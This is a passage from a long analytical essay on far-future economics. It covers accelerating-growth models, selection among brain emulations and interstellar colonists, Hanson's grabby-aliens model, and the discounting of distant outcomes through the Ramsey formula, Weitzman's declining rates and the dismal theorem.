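where size means population or output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is constant. Kremer found a value of about 1 for population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a century, the next takes 50 years and the one after that 25, and all the later doublings together fit into one more century. The formula then gives an infinite population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar equation to date this event to 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked within a few years of their article and has since fallen below 1% a year, because people with higher incomes began having fewer children.

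Kremer's best evidence doesn't depend much on ancient output figures. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the rest of the world. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is exactly the order Kremer's theory predicts, though five regions are a small sample and they also differed in crops and animals.

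Roodman applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, so that an epidemic or an early invention could shift the whole later path. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which makes each doubling take about 68% as long as the last. Output still becomes infinite in a finite time, with a median date of 2047. Johansen and Sornette (2000) had earlier estimated 2052, give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

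Roodman thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, which physics rules out. When he let production use up natural resources in one simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He also points out that economists' standard models produce steady growth only because they assume that some input, such as technology, grows steadily by itself. If every input depends on output, growth usually speeds up or dies away. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 3%. His work also connects to the models of machine labour, since machines that do research could restore the feedback from output to ideas, which falling birth rates have weakened.

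The smooth curve has been a poor forecast, though. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than Roodman's model implies, and growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind it. With data up to 2000, his method gives a median date of 2031 for infinite output. Adding data up to 2019 moves that date back 16 years, to 2047. If he uses De Long's series up to 2000 instead, the date is 2022. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the trend from 1300 to 1950 also fails as a forecast, because it leads to infinite growth before the end of the twentieth century. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure this one won't.

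### Doubts about both patterns

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the long-run effects of AI, examined the case for smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He asked whether the growth rate had really risen along with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Everyone agrees that it rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, so the useful evidence comes from before then. When he fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population before 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's figure but not a constant growth rate. Garfinkel put little weight even on this result, because the data are so bad.

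He thought Hanson's sequence of modes the neatest alternative, but he doubted that growth before industry followed any clean curve. Foragers, farmers and factory owners may have grown richer or more numerous for quite different reasons. The population figures in De Long's table, taken at face value, support his doubts:

| Period | Population (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 1,200 years |
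| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,560 years |
| AD 1000 to 1700 | 265 to 610 | 580 years |

Hanson's 909 years is a fair average of these periods, but it describes none of them well. Growth also didn't accelerate steadily, because it slowed to about a third of its earlier pace after AD 1 and then recovered. Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth to argue that this century may be the most important in history, called the fit reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*. The fit may be reasonable over ten thousand years, but the long period between the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry contributes very little to it.

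Some economists doubt that growth within the industrial era is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity tends to rise by a similar absolute amount each year, not a similar percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also found that the additive pattern fits better across countries and periods. Productivity is only one part of total output, so this doesn't refute Hanson directly. But it suggests that the Industrial Revolution may have been several modest steps, as in Hanson's four-mode version, which would make forecasts extrapolated from it more modest.

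### What two transitions can support

Hanson described the historical argument for monthly doubling as a weak clue, but one of the few concrete clues available. Caplan called the argument worthless and replied on Econlib that a far better clue is that "almost all fantastic claims are false". He put the probability of monthly doubling near zero before considering the specific evidence, and thought a couple of flimsy arguments could not raise it much.

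On Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry, and that Caplan's prior came from intuition, which would also have led people to dismiss manned flight in 1850. This is a good objection to putting the probability of any large jump near zero. In Hanson's data, world output doubled about 26 times while the growth mode changed twice, or once every 13 doublings. At today's pace, the next four doublings would take about 90 years, and if the past rate of change continued, the chance of another new growth mode in that time would be roughly 27%. This estimate is crude and has all the faults of the data, but Caplan would need strong reasons to lower it to almost nothing, and the bottlenecks he describes are a better argument than his prior.

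The size of the jump is harder to predict. Suppose someone in 1700 had known only the speed-up from hunting to farming, and had applied it to farming's doubling time of 909 years. They would have predicted a new doubling time of 3.7 years. They would have been right that growth was about to accelerate, but world output has never doubled in much less than 14 years, so their predicted doubling time would have been too short by a factor of almost four.

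Two speed-ups are also weak evidence about a third, even if both are accurate. If the logarithms of all such ratios are normally distributed, as statisticians usually assume for growth factors, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from 49 minutes to 12 years. Hanson narrows the range by adding an earlier transition, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting. Maximum brain size doubled every 34 million years, which gives a third ratio of about 152 and shrinks the range to between three days and two months. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from comparing brain size with economic output, which Hanson himself says are not directly comparable.

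Hanson's account suggests looking for a new growth mode while it is still small, because it should already be growing at its own fast rate before it affects the whole economy. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. An obvious candidate today is the stock of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months. If the whole economy came to grow at that rate, it would more than triple each year. That would astonish Caplan, but it would still be several times slower than the monthly doubling in *The Age of Em*.

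## Competition and selection over very long periods

In Hanson's account of growth, a small activity that expands faster than the rest of the economy eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy. The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. If parents pass a habit or value on to their offspring, and those who have it multiply faster, its share of the population grows regardless of what most people want. Biologists call this process selection. A forecaster who relies on it doesn't need to know what most agents prefer, which is a great advantage when the agents are emulations or aliens.

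### The argument and its conditions

Selection changes a population only under certain conditions:

- Agents differ in the way they behave.
- Their offspring or copies tend to behave as they do.
- Some ways of behaving lead to more offspring than others.
- No authority is both willing and able to stop the process.

Suppose that 1% of a population has a trait that makes its numbers grow 2% faster per generation than everyone else's. The ratio of the minority to the majority starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.02 each generation, so the two groups are equal after g generations, where

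1.02ᵍ = 99

This gives a g of just over 232, so the minority passes half the population in the 233rd generation. Its share is only 7% after 100 generations and 35% after 200, but it reaches 99% after 465. The majority loses share because it grows more slowly, even if its numbers never fall. At 25 years per generation, the minority would take about 5,800 years to pass half.

Small changes in the conditions could prevent this result. The faster-growing minority would lose its whole advantage if just 2% of its children adopted the majority's ways in each generation, or if an authority taxed it enough to remove its 2% lead.

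### The values of copied minds

In 1994 Hanson argued that our values still roughly suit the lives of our distant ancestors, because the world has changed too quickly for selection to keep up. He treated declining populations in Europe as a temporary result of this lag. He thought small groups that value very large families might come to dominate in the long run, citing the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that had averaged nine children per family for a century. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, which shows that people don't reliably inherit such values.

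Emulations would inherit values far more reliably than human children do, because a copy starts with all of the original's values. Copies also would not need time to grow up. If each generation took one day, 233 generations would take about eight months.

Selection would begin among the people first scanned. It would favour capable people who find life worth living even when it is hard and badly paid. Hanson expected investors to speed up selection by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Once their copies filled most jobs, further change would depend on how far values drift with age and experience.

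This later stage is less certain, because accurate copying also leaves little variation for selection to work on. Hanson answered that copies would try hard to differ from one another, as identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart. But copies could differ in their hobbies and still share their deeper values. The early stage needs only the variation that already exists among people, so it is the safer prediction for an era that might last a year or two.

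Hanson expected selection to favour whatever brings a lineage of copies the highest financial return in the long run. Emulations reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population. Those who copied themselves for pleasure would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Leisure would survive only to the extent that it paid for itself. The desire for children would be a handicap, because raising them costs far more than copying an adult. Attitudes to death would also change, because a lineage would do better if its members regarded the end of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party they attended drunk.

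Selection would still favor caution about risks that strike a whole lineage at once. Suppose that in each period a lineage can put money into a venture that either triples it or loses it all, with equal chances. A lineage that invests everything each time has the highest average wealth, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten periods. Investing half its wealth each time brings no growth in the long run, while investing a quarter brings about 6% a period, the best rate available. If each copy runs a separate risk, the lineage can accept bad odds for any one of them.

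### Colonists at the frontier

Selection could also determine how colonists behave as they spread between the stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of settlement in which "seeds" fly to "oases", such as stars with useful resources, found colonies there and eventually send out more seeds. The model's inputs are the resources a colony has gathered after a given time, the resources needed to make a seed, the losses in flight, and the chance that somebody else has already taken the destination. Faster or better-protected seeds take more resources to make. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it.

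The number of new colonies that one colony founds at the empty frontier is

resources ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched for each survivor)

If this number is below 1, the colonists die out. If it is above 1, some could leave a little earlier, launch fewer seeds and pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore settles at the highest speed for which the number is 1.

Suppose seeds travel ten light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and only one in 64 arrives. If a colony starts with the resources for one seed and doubles them every five years, it can launch 64 seeds after 30 years. The wave of colonization then advances ten light years every 50 years, or at 20% of light speed. A more patient colony could wait 40 years, launch 256 seeds and found four new colonies. But its descendants would advance at only 17% of light speed and would arrive after others had taken the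 best places.

Hanson derives 21 results from the model, several of them surprising. Frontier colonists would value tougher seeds very highly. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, doubling the seeds' toughness raises the odds to one in a million, so each tougher seed is worth a million of the old kind. Colonists would also wait to leave home until growth there had slowed, because a colony that is still growing quickly gains more seeds by staying. Hanson suggests that the same might apply to the first departures from our solar system.

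Colonists who fell behind the frontier would find more of the oases occupied. They would stay longer at each one and accept poorer destinations. Those who stayed after the main departure would still have inherited a desire to keep up with the wave, so they would hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations. Most of the settled region would end up nearly empty, with large amounts of starlight and dust unused because nobody could turn them into seeds quickly enough.

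A colonization wave could therefore have passed our solar system long ago and missed it, even though nearby stars look untouched. If so, astronomers should eventually see a wall of activity at some distance, a local shortage of the resources needed for the fastest growth, and perhaps the wreckage of failed seeds.

The claim that the region behind the frontier would be empty is the least secure part of this picture. Hanson acknowledges that slower colonists could follow the first wave and use what it left. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the first wave's volume if it travelled at under 79% of the first wave's speed (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). That volume could still be vast, and the people living there could have quite different values.

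The argument also requires many generations. Colonists moving ten light years at a time would take about 10,000 generations to cross our galaxy, which gives selection plenty of time. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range launches, which would involve few generations and could lead to different strategies. If a civilisation sent probes directly to thousands of distant galaxies, the founders' values might matter more than selection along the way.

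Even a race for speed need not use up everything of value. In the example above, a colony that spent 5% of its resources on living well would have to wait about four months longer to launch 64 seeds, which would slow its wave by 0.7%. Within a single wave, the colony would eventually lose its place at the frontier because of this delay. But if two civilisations set out at the same time and met in the middle, the one that lived well would lose very little territory.

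The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman rejected the premise of rapid expansion. In 1983 they argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle a galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) gives the usual objection, that explanations that require every civilisation to behave the same way commit a "monocultural fallacy", since one exception would be enough to start a wave of expansion. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build probes to hunt down self-copying probes. This is a better answer, because those civilisations could stop the exceptions.

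### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, apply similar reasoning to the whole universe. They define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand steadily, last until another such civilisation displaces them, visibly change the regions they control, and keep civilisations like ours from arising there. Even if only a few civilisations were grabby, they would occupy most of the space over long periods.

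The model starts from a puzzle about our date. Suppose that life has to pass n unlikely steps to reach our level, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all within a time T is then proportional to

Tⁿ

Suppose a planet's chance of producing a civilisation rises with the nth power of the time it stays habitable. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should appear long after today, and ours is surprisingly early. Grabby aliens would explain why we are early, because a civilisation can find the universe empty only if it arises before they fill it.

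The model has three parameters:

- The power n comes from the Earth's history. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. With n hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, each of these periods should last about 5.4 ÷ (n + 1) billion years. The two figures imply an n of 12.5 and 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
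- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date. They assume that if our descendants became grabby, our date would be a typical one for such a beginning.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the light from a civilisation that starts 100 million light years away and spreads at 10% of light speed arrives 900 million years before the colonists do. At 90% of light speed, it arrives only 11 million years before them. If grabby civilisations are common but we see none, they probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

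Hanson and colleagues conclude from these estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

The forecast is discouraging for anyone searching for quieter aliens. We should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 arise for each one that becomes grabby. If each lasts a million years, we should expect one there now only if the ratio is above ten million to one. Someone who gives humanity a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect to find nobody close by.

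In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers the astronomer David Kipping's objection that nobody knows whether the hard steps were real. In a related criticism, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that conditions on Earth may have delayed complex life until the environment could support it, after which something like humans was fairly predictable. Hanson replies that if so, intelligent life should be common, and the chance that it ever becomes visible from afar must be tiny, which would be bad news for us.

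Kipping also prefers a simpler solution to the puzzle, that small, long-lived stars called M-dwarfs don't host observers like us. They make up about three-quarters of all stars, and *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that they are unlikely hosts. Hanson and his co-authors answer that life might take many routes, for example on ocean worlds, which avoid most of the problems of small stars. Much depends on this, though. By their own figures, if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and n is 6, we are among the earliest 10% or so of civilisations, which is hardly unusual enough to need an explanation that involves half the universe.

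The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such high speeds require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson points to promising designs for 15% of light speed and to the millions of years that aliens may have had to improve on them. Fifteen percent is still well below the speed his model needs. The estimate of speed also fails if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without making large visible changes, and recommends looking for artefacts and weak traces of technology. Hanson and colleagues accept that astronomers could then infer little about speed from the sky, and suggest looking for the faint circular borders of alien regions.

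A more basic difficulty is deciding which observers to count. The argument treats us as a typical civilisation among those that arise outside grabby territory. But if grabby civilisations last for billions of years, nearly all observers will live inside them, and our position among all observers would be extremely unusual, which counts against the model. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* therefore repeats the analysis under several rules for reasoning from our own position. The choice of rule is a philosophical question that astronomical observation cannot settle, so the forecast of when we might meet aliens is much less certain than it looks from the numbers.

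### Whether competition finds what works best

Farrell doubts that competition must soon make societies efficient just because it changes them, though many economists take this for granted. He accepts that selection may lead to new equilibria, but thinks it will do so haltingly and in unexpected ways. Firms in real markets come to resemble each other to a limited extent, but he thinks politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain this at least as much as firms finding the best way to organise.

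Hanson asks in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* whether Farrell really thinks moves away from efficiency are as likely as moves towards it. If they are, economic historians have been fooling themselves whenever they used efficiency to explain the past. Hanson suspects that Farrell accepts a general tendency towards efficiency.

Competition tends to favor efficient firms, but it can still leave a great deal of inefficiency. Chad Syverson found in 2004 that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. One reason is that a firm's strengths are hard to reproduce, since a manager can imitate a successful rival's rules but cannot duplicate its staff. A successful firm of emulations could copy whole teams, so selection among such firms should work faster than it does among firms today.

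Copying would not help with practices that are useful only when they are common. Suppose two standards for exchanging data compete, and each becomes more useful as more people use it. Even if the new standard is twice as useful per fellow user, it attracts people only once it has more than a third of the market, so it would die out if it started at 1%. Much of law, language and politics works this way, and in such cases the 2% advantage in the earlier example would never have appeared.

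Selection also rewards growth that may be wasteful, and on this point Hanson's own model supports Farrell. The frontier colonists in the model use up resources racing to the next star because nobody owns it. With enforceable property rights, they could use fewer resources on travel and have more left to enjoy.

### Ending selection or redirecting it

Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate at the crucial time. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but little restrains competition on larger scales. Even within the human body, the restraint is imperfect. It keeps some 30 trillion cells working together for decades, yet about 40% of people develop cancer, in which some cells multiply in ways that harm the body.

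In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a future in which agents who care only about multiplying displace those who spend time on art, love or play. Some of these activities might survive because they advertise an agent's health or skill, but he saw no guarantee that they would. He thought people might need a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, to keep control. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or something stranger. It could tax the fastest growers and subsidise ways of life that people value.

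In the earlier example, a tax that removed a 2% advantage would be enough. It would be easy to impose while the fast growers were 1% of the population, but much harder once they were a third of it. With space colonists, a government would have to set their values before departure and make sure that their machines copied those values without error, because it could not catch colonists who had left at close to the speed of light. A singleton could also make bad values permanent, so Bostrom's remedy carries an existential risk of its own.

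Carl Shulman suggested in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that emulations might achieve such coordination without first having a world government. A group of copies with the same aims might accept deletion whenever it served the group. The group could test copies by tempting them in simulations, save the versions that stayed loyal, and regularly reset to those versions before anyone's values drifted. This would remove variation and so largely stop selection within the group.

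Selection between groups would continue, and would probably favour those whose members sacrifice themselves most readily. But such groups could also make agreements that people cannot, for instance by letting a rival inspect a copy to check that its promises are sincere. A few groups might then agree to end the competition, or one might take over, since it could build an army that never mutinied. Loyal copies therefore make it more feasible to control selection, but the surviving values would be those of whichever groups came to power, and people outside those groups might have no say.

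### An economy without conscious beneficiaries

If nobody controls selection, it could in principle remove everyone the economy is supposed to serve. Alexander develops this worry from what the philosopher Nick Land calls the Ascended Economy. An economy needs people only as workers, investors and consumers. Robots could replace the workers and trading programs could replace the investors, while companies and governments already do much of the buying. A mine could sell copper to a chip factory that sells its chips to the mine, and both could grow forever without making anything a person wants.

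Alexander sees emulations as an early stage of this process, because they have already lost their biological bodies and the ability to have children normally. If employers also removed sexual desire and every stray thought, he thinks the result would hardly differ in any interesting way from an economy of machines. He isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander values leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in work as human or as having moral value, even though many of the people we most admire are workaholics. Hanson also doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early emulation era, because he thinks breaks, friendships and wandering minds help people work. But he offers no long-term assurances, and says it is reasonable to worry about what we might lose.

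This is a good answer about workaholics, who are plainly conscious and often enjoy their work, but it doesn't address what might come later. If selection keeps only what is profitable, inner experience will survive only while the brain processes that produce it are worth their cost. In 2004, Bostrom described how firms might replace minds piece by piece with cheaper specialised programs until nothing conscious was left. Nobody can say how likely this is, because we don't know whether efficient programs would also be conscious.

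Owners could face the same pressure as workers. Suppose two kinds of firm earn 10% a year, but one pays its human shareholders enough that it grows by only 8%, while the other reinvests everything. If the second kind starts with 1% of all capital, it will own more than half of it after about 250 years. People could prevent this with a law that required firms to pay their owners, provided they still controlled the government and no firm could move beyond its reach.

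## Putting a value on far-future outcomes

An economist can predict that firms which pay nothing to their shareholders will outgrow firms that pay them something, without judging whether that would be bad. To rank outcomes, economists need a standard, and the one they use most is efficiency. In the version that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

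### Efficiency when the population changes

Copying lawyers passes this test easily. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, copying cut a lawyer's pay from $90,000 to $15,000 a year. Clients would gain about $260 million a year from cheaper and more plentiful legal work, while the 1,000 original lawyers would lose at most $90 million. Copying would be efficient even if those lawyers, like the humans without assets discussed earlier, received nothing.

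This calculation gives no weight to the copies, who greatly outnumber the original lawyers. Economists measure a gain by what a person would pay for it, but they can't ask people who don't exist yet. Once the copies exist, they would pay all they have to stay alive, but they would have almost nothing because they earn only enough to cover their running costs. Yet they might demand more than anyone could afford before agreeing to be deleted.

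The test can therefore reject both starting something and stopping it. Suppose some other use of copying would bring existing people gains of $60 million a year and losses of $100 million. Starting it fails the test. But once it has started, stopping it means deleting thousands of people, and the $40 million a year saved would not come close to compensating them, so stopping it fails too. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results even with a fixed population, but his cases depend on particular shifts in prices and incomes. Here the contradiction can arise whenever a decision creates people who want to live.

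The two obvious rules for comparing populations of different sizes, ranking them by total or by average well-being, can give opposite answers. Suppose a well-paid lawyer's life contains 10 units of well-being and a subsistence copy's life contains 1. If copying replaces 1,000 good lives with about 14,700 modest ones, total well-being rises from 10,000 to about 14,700 while the average falls from 10 to 1. Ranking by the total always favours a large enough population of lives barely worth living over a smaller, happier one, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Ranking by the average treats adding a very happy person to a slightly happier population as a loss. Emulations also make it unclear how to count lives. A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, and the end of an hour-long spur could count as either a death or a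 forgotten hour.

In a review of *The Age of Em* for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, the sociologist Steve Fuller described Hanson as open to counting emulations among those whose welfare matters. Hanson called the description fair on Overcoming Bias. He added that only half of those who imagine entering a Star Trek transporter think the person who steps out will be them, while nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they were the person who entered. If he is right, people deciding whether to allow emulation will care less about the emulations than the emulations will later care about them. Votes taken before and after the change could then give opposite results, even if everyone voted sincerely.

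### Whether to promote emulation

Baum complained that the book favours emulation without properly considering whether it would be good. He quoted a passage that proposes subsidies to speed the arrival of the new era and to make the transition smoother, more equal or more transparent. Because he expected humans to die out or barely survive, he called this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

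Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of an emulation world. He was confident that others would address the question because so many people seemed eager to judge such a world. A section near the end of his book neutrally reviews ways to evaluate it. He thought readers would always find a position in a book like his and then complain that he had not defended it well enough.

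This reply fits most of the book but not the passage Baum quoted. Subsidising something's early arrival makes sense only if you expect it to be good. The other subsidies are easier to defend, because even people who dread emulation would want an orderly transition. Speed may also add little value. If a good outcome would last 10,000 years, bringing it forward by one year adds only 0.01% to its length, and a rushed transition that went wrong could easily lose more than that. Hanson says that humans should worry most about what comes after the year or two of the emulation era, which is a reason not to hurry.

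### The Ramsey formula

People who agree on whose gains count still have to compare gains at different dates. Economists usually do this with a formula based on work that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for goods, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much; if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The last term, ρ (rho), is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later.

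The main dispute is about ρ. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy for the British government set it at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits. With η at 1 and consumption growth at 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known climate model, preferred a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% if consumption grows at 2%. A loss of $1 million a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at 1.4%, but only about $4,100 at 5.5%.

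Ramsey had called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and Stern agreed that a person's date of birth should not affect how much they count. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people actually require when they save and invest. A very low ρ also has an awkward consequence. In a simple economy where investment earns 4% a year and is the only source of growth, the best share of income to save is

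(4% − ρ) ÷ (η × 4%)

Stern's values for ρ and η give 97.5%, which nobody would accept. Raising η to 2 brings it down to about 49%.

Market returns can't settle the ethical question, because they mostly reflect how living people value their own futures. But they matter as an opportunity cost, as they did for Krugman's merchant on Trantor. If a bond would return more than a dam, future people would be better off with the bond, provided nobody spends the money before it reaches them.

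In Hanson's economy, g also depends on whose consumption is measured. Output doubles every month, but a typical emulation's consumption hardly grows, so for that emulation ηg is close to zero. For a human investor whose spending doubles every month, g is over 800% a year. An economist who used a single discount rate for both would first have to choose which growth rate to use.

### When the discount rate is uncertain

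Discounting at a constant rate has effects that few people accept. At 4% a year, a cataclysm 400 years from now matters only about a fiftieth as much as the same cataclysm 300 years from now, though almost nobody sees much difference between the two dates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) found a way to avoid this that relies on uncertainty about distant-future returns on investment and doesn't require anyone to change their ethics.

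Suppose the rate will be either 4% or 1% for ever, with equal chances. It is tempting to average the rates and use 2.5%. Weitzman showed that one should instead average the discount factors, which are the present values of a future dollar under each rate. For $1 million, with continuous discounting, these are the results:

| Years ahead | Value at 4% | Value at 1% | Average value | Effective rate |
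|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $135,335 | $606,531 | $370,933 | 1.98% |
| 100 | $18,316 | $367,879 | $193,098 | 1.64% |
| 200 | $335 | $135,335 | $67,835 | 1.35% |
| 400 | 11 cents | $18,316 | $9,158 | 1.17% |

At 2.5%, $1 million in 200 years would be worth $6,738, a tenth of the correct average. The effective rate falls with time because compounding shrinks the 4% case faster than the 1% case. After 200 years almost all of the average comes from the 1% case, and in the limit only the lowest possible rate matters. The cataclysm 400 years away now matters more than a third as much as the one 300 years away.

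Weitzman's proof assumes that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff is unrelated to how well the economy does. A new flood barrier might meet both conditions, but preventing human extinction meets neither. The rates also have to be persistent, because high and low rates that alternated every few years would largely cancel out over two centuries. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) measured the effect using two centuries of American interest rates. The data were not enough to establish whether rates wander indefinitely or return to a long-run average, and the effect is larger if they wander.

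In 2004, Christian Gollier raised a puzzle by calculating the future value of a present investment instead of the present value of a future payment. Over 200 years, a dollar grows to $2,981 at 4% and to $7.39 at 1%. The average is about $1,494, equivalent to an effective rate of 3.65%, and over longer periods the effective rate approaches the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. An extra dollar is worth less to the rich people of a high-return future than to the poorer people of a low-return one, and once economists allow for this, both methods give a rate that declines towards the lowest possible rate.

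Britain and France use declining discount rates, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer, writing with Maureen Cropper, discuss whether the United States should do the same. British officials start at 3.5% and use 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The agricultural economist David Pannell, in *328. Weitzman discounting* (Pannell Discussions, 2019), recommends the method for projects with effects over a century or more. He would also allow for uncertainty about the project's other important features, which is sensible because a precise discount rate is little help if the benefits are guesses.

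### Losses without limit

In 2009 Weitzman published a more alarming result, which he called the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people should give up now to leave one more unit of consumption for a future that might go catastrophically wrong.

Scientists have limited data on how much the climate could warm, so they are uncertain about the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. Allowing for this produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. The usual formula also makes an extra dollar more valuable without limit as people get poorer. With η at 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth a hundred times as much. If each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the last, each worse case adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value, which is therefore infinite. The theorem applies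 when the tail is fat enough for this to happen. If each further fall were a thousand times less likely, the expected value would be finite.

Uncertainty about ρ can have a similar effect. A loss of $1 a year for ever, discounted at ρ, has a present value of $1 ÷ ρ. If ρ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2%, the average present value is infinite, because $1 ÷ ρ grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* combines this idea with fat-tailed warming. In that model, even an infinitesimal probability that ρ is near zero makes the expected loss grow without bound.

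Nordhaus replied to the dismal theorem in 2009, pointing out that it depends on what its formula assumes about consumption close to zero, where nobody has any evidence. It would also require society to spend almost any amount to remove a minute chance of disaster from asteroids, engineered diseases or runaway machines, which people plainly don't do. When he ran his climate model with extreme settings, catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply and governments failed to react. The theorem, by contrast, leaves no room for people to learn and change course.

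*Policymaking for Posterity* (Summers and Zeckhauser, 2008) also rejects infinite losses, even for human extinction, although it favours lower discount rates for the far future. Rejecting infinite losses seems right. People accept small risks of death for modest sums every day, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. If each of eight billion lives were worth $10 million, losing them all would cost $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of this would be worth $80 million, a large but finite sum. Including future generations would raise the figure by an amount that depends on the discount rate and on whether possible people count.

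Weitzman knew that a finite limit on the loss would remove the infinity, but he argued that the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst set the limit. Nordhaus's reply does not refute this weaker claim. Pannell quotes Weitzman's later conclusion that catastrophic risks should make economists less confident in their cost–benefit analysis of climate change and lead them to "adopt a more modest tone".

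### Power laws and refuges

Records of past disasters give some evidence about how fat the tails are. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which the chance of an event more severe than s is

k s^(−α)

where k is a constant and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, small events do most of the total harm; if it is below 1, the largest do. Hanson collected these published estimates, measuring severity by deaths:

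| Disaster | α |
|---|---|
| Tornadoes and terrorist attacks | 1.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 |
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 |

With an α of 0.41, a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare. Wars in each tenfold range of size should therefore cause almost four times as many deaths, on average, as those in the range below. Anyone willing to spend money to prevent small wars should be willing to spend far more to prevent enormous ones.

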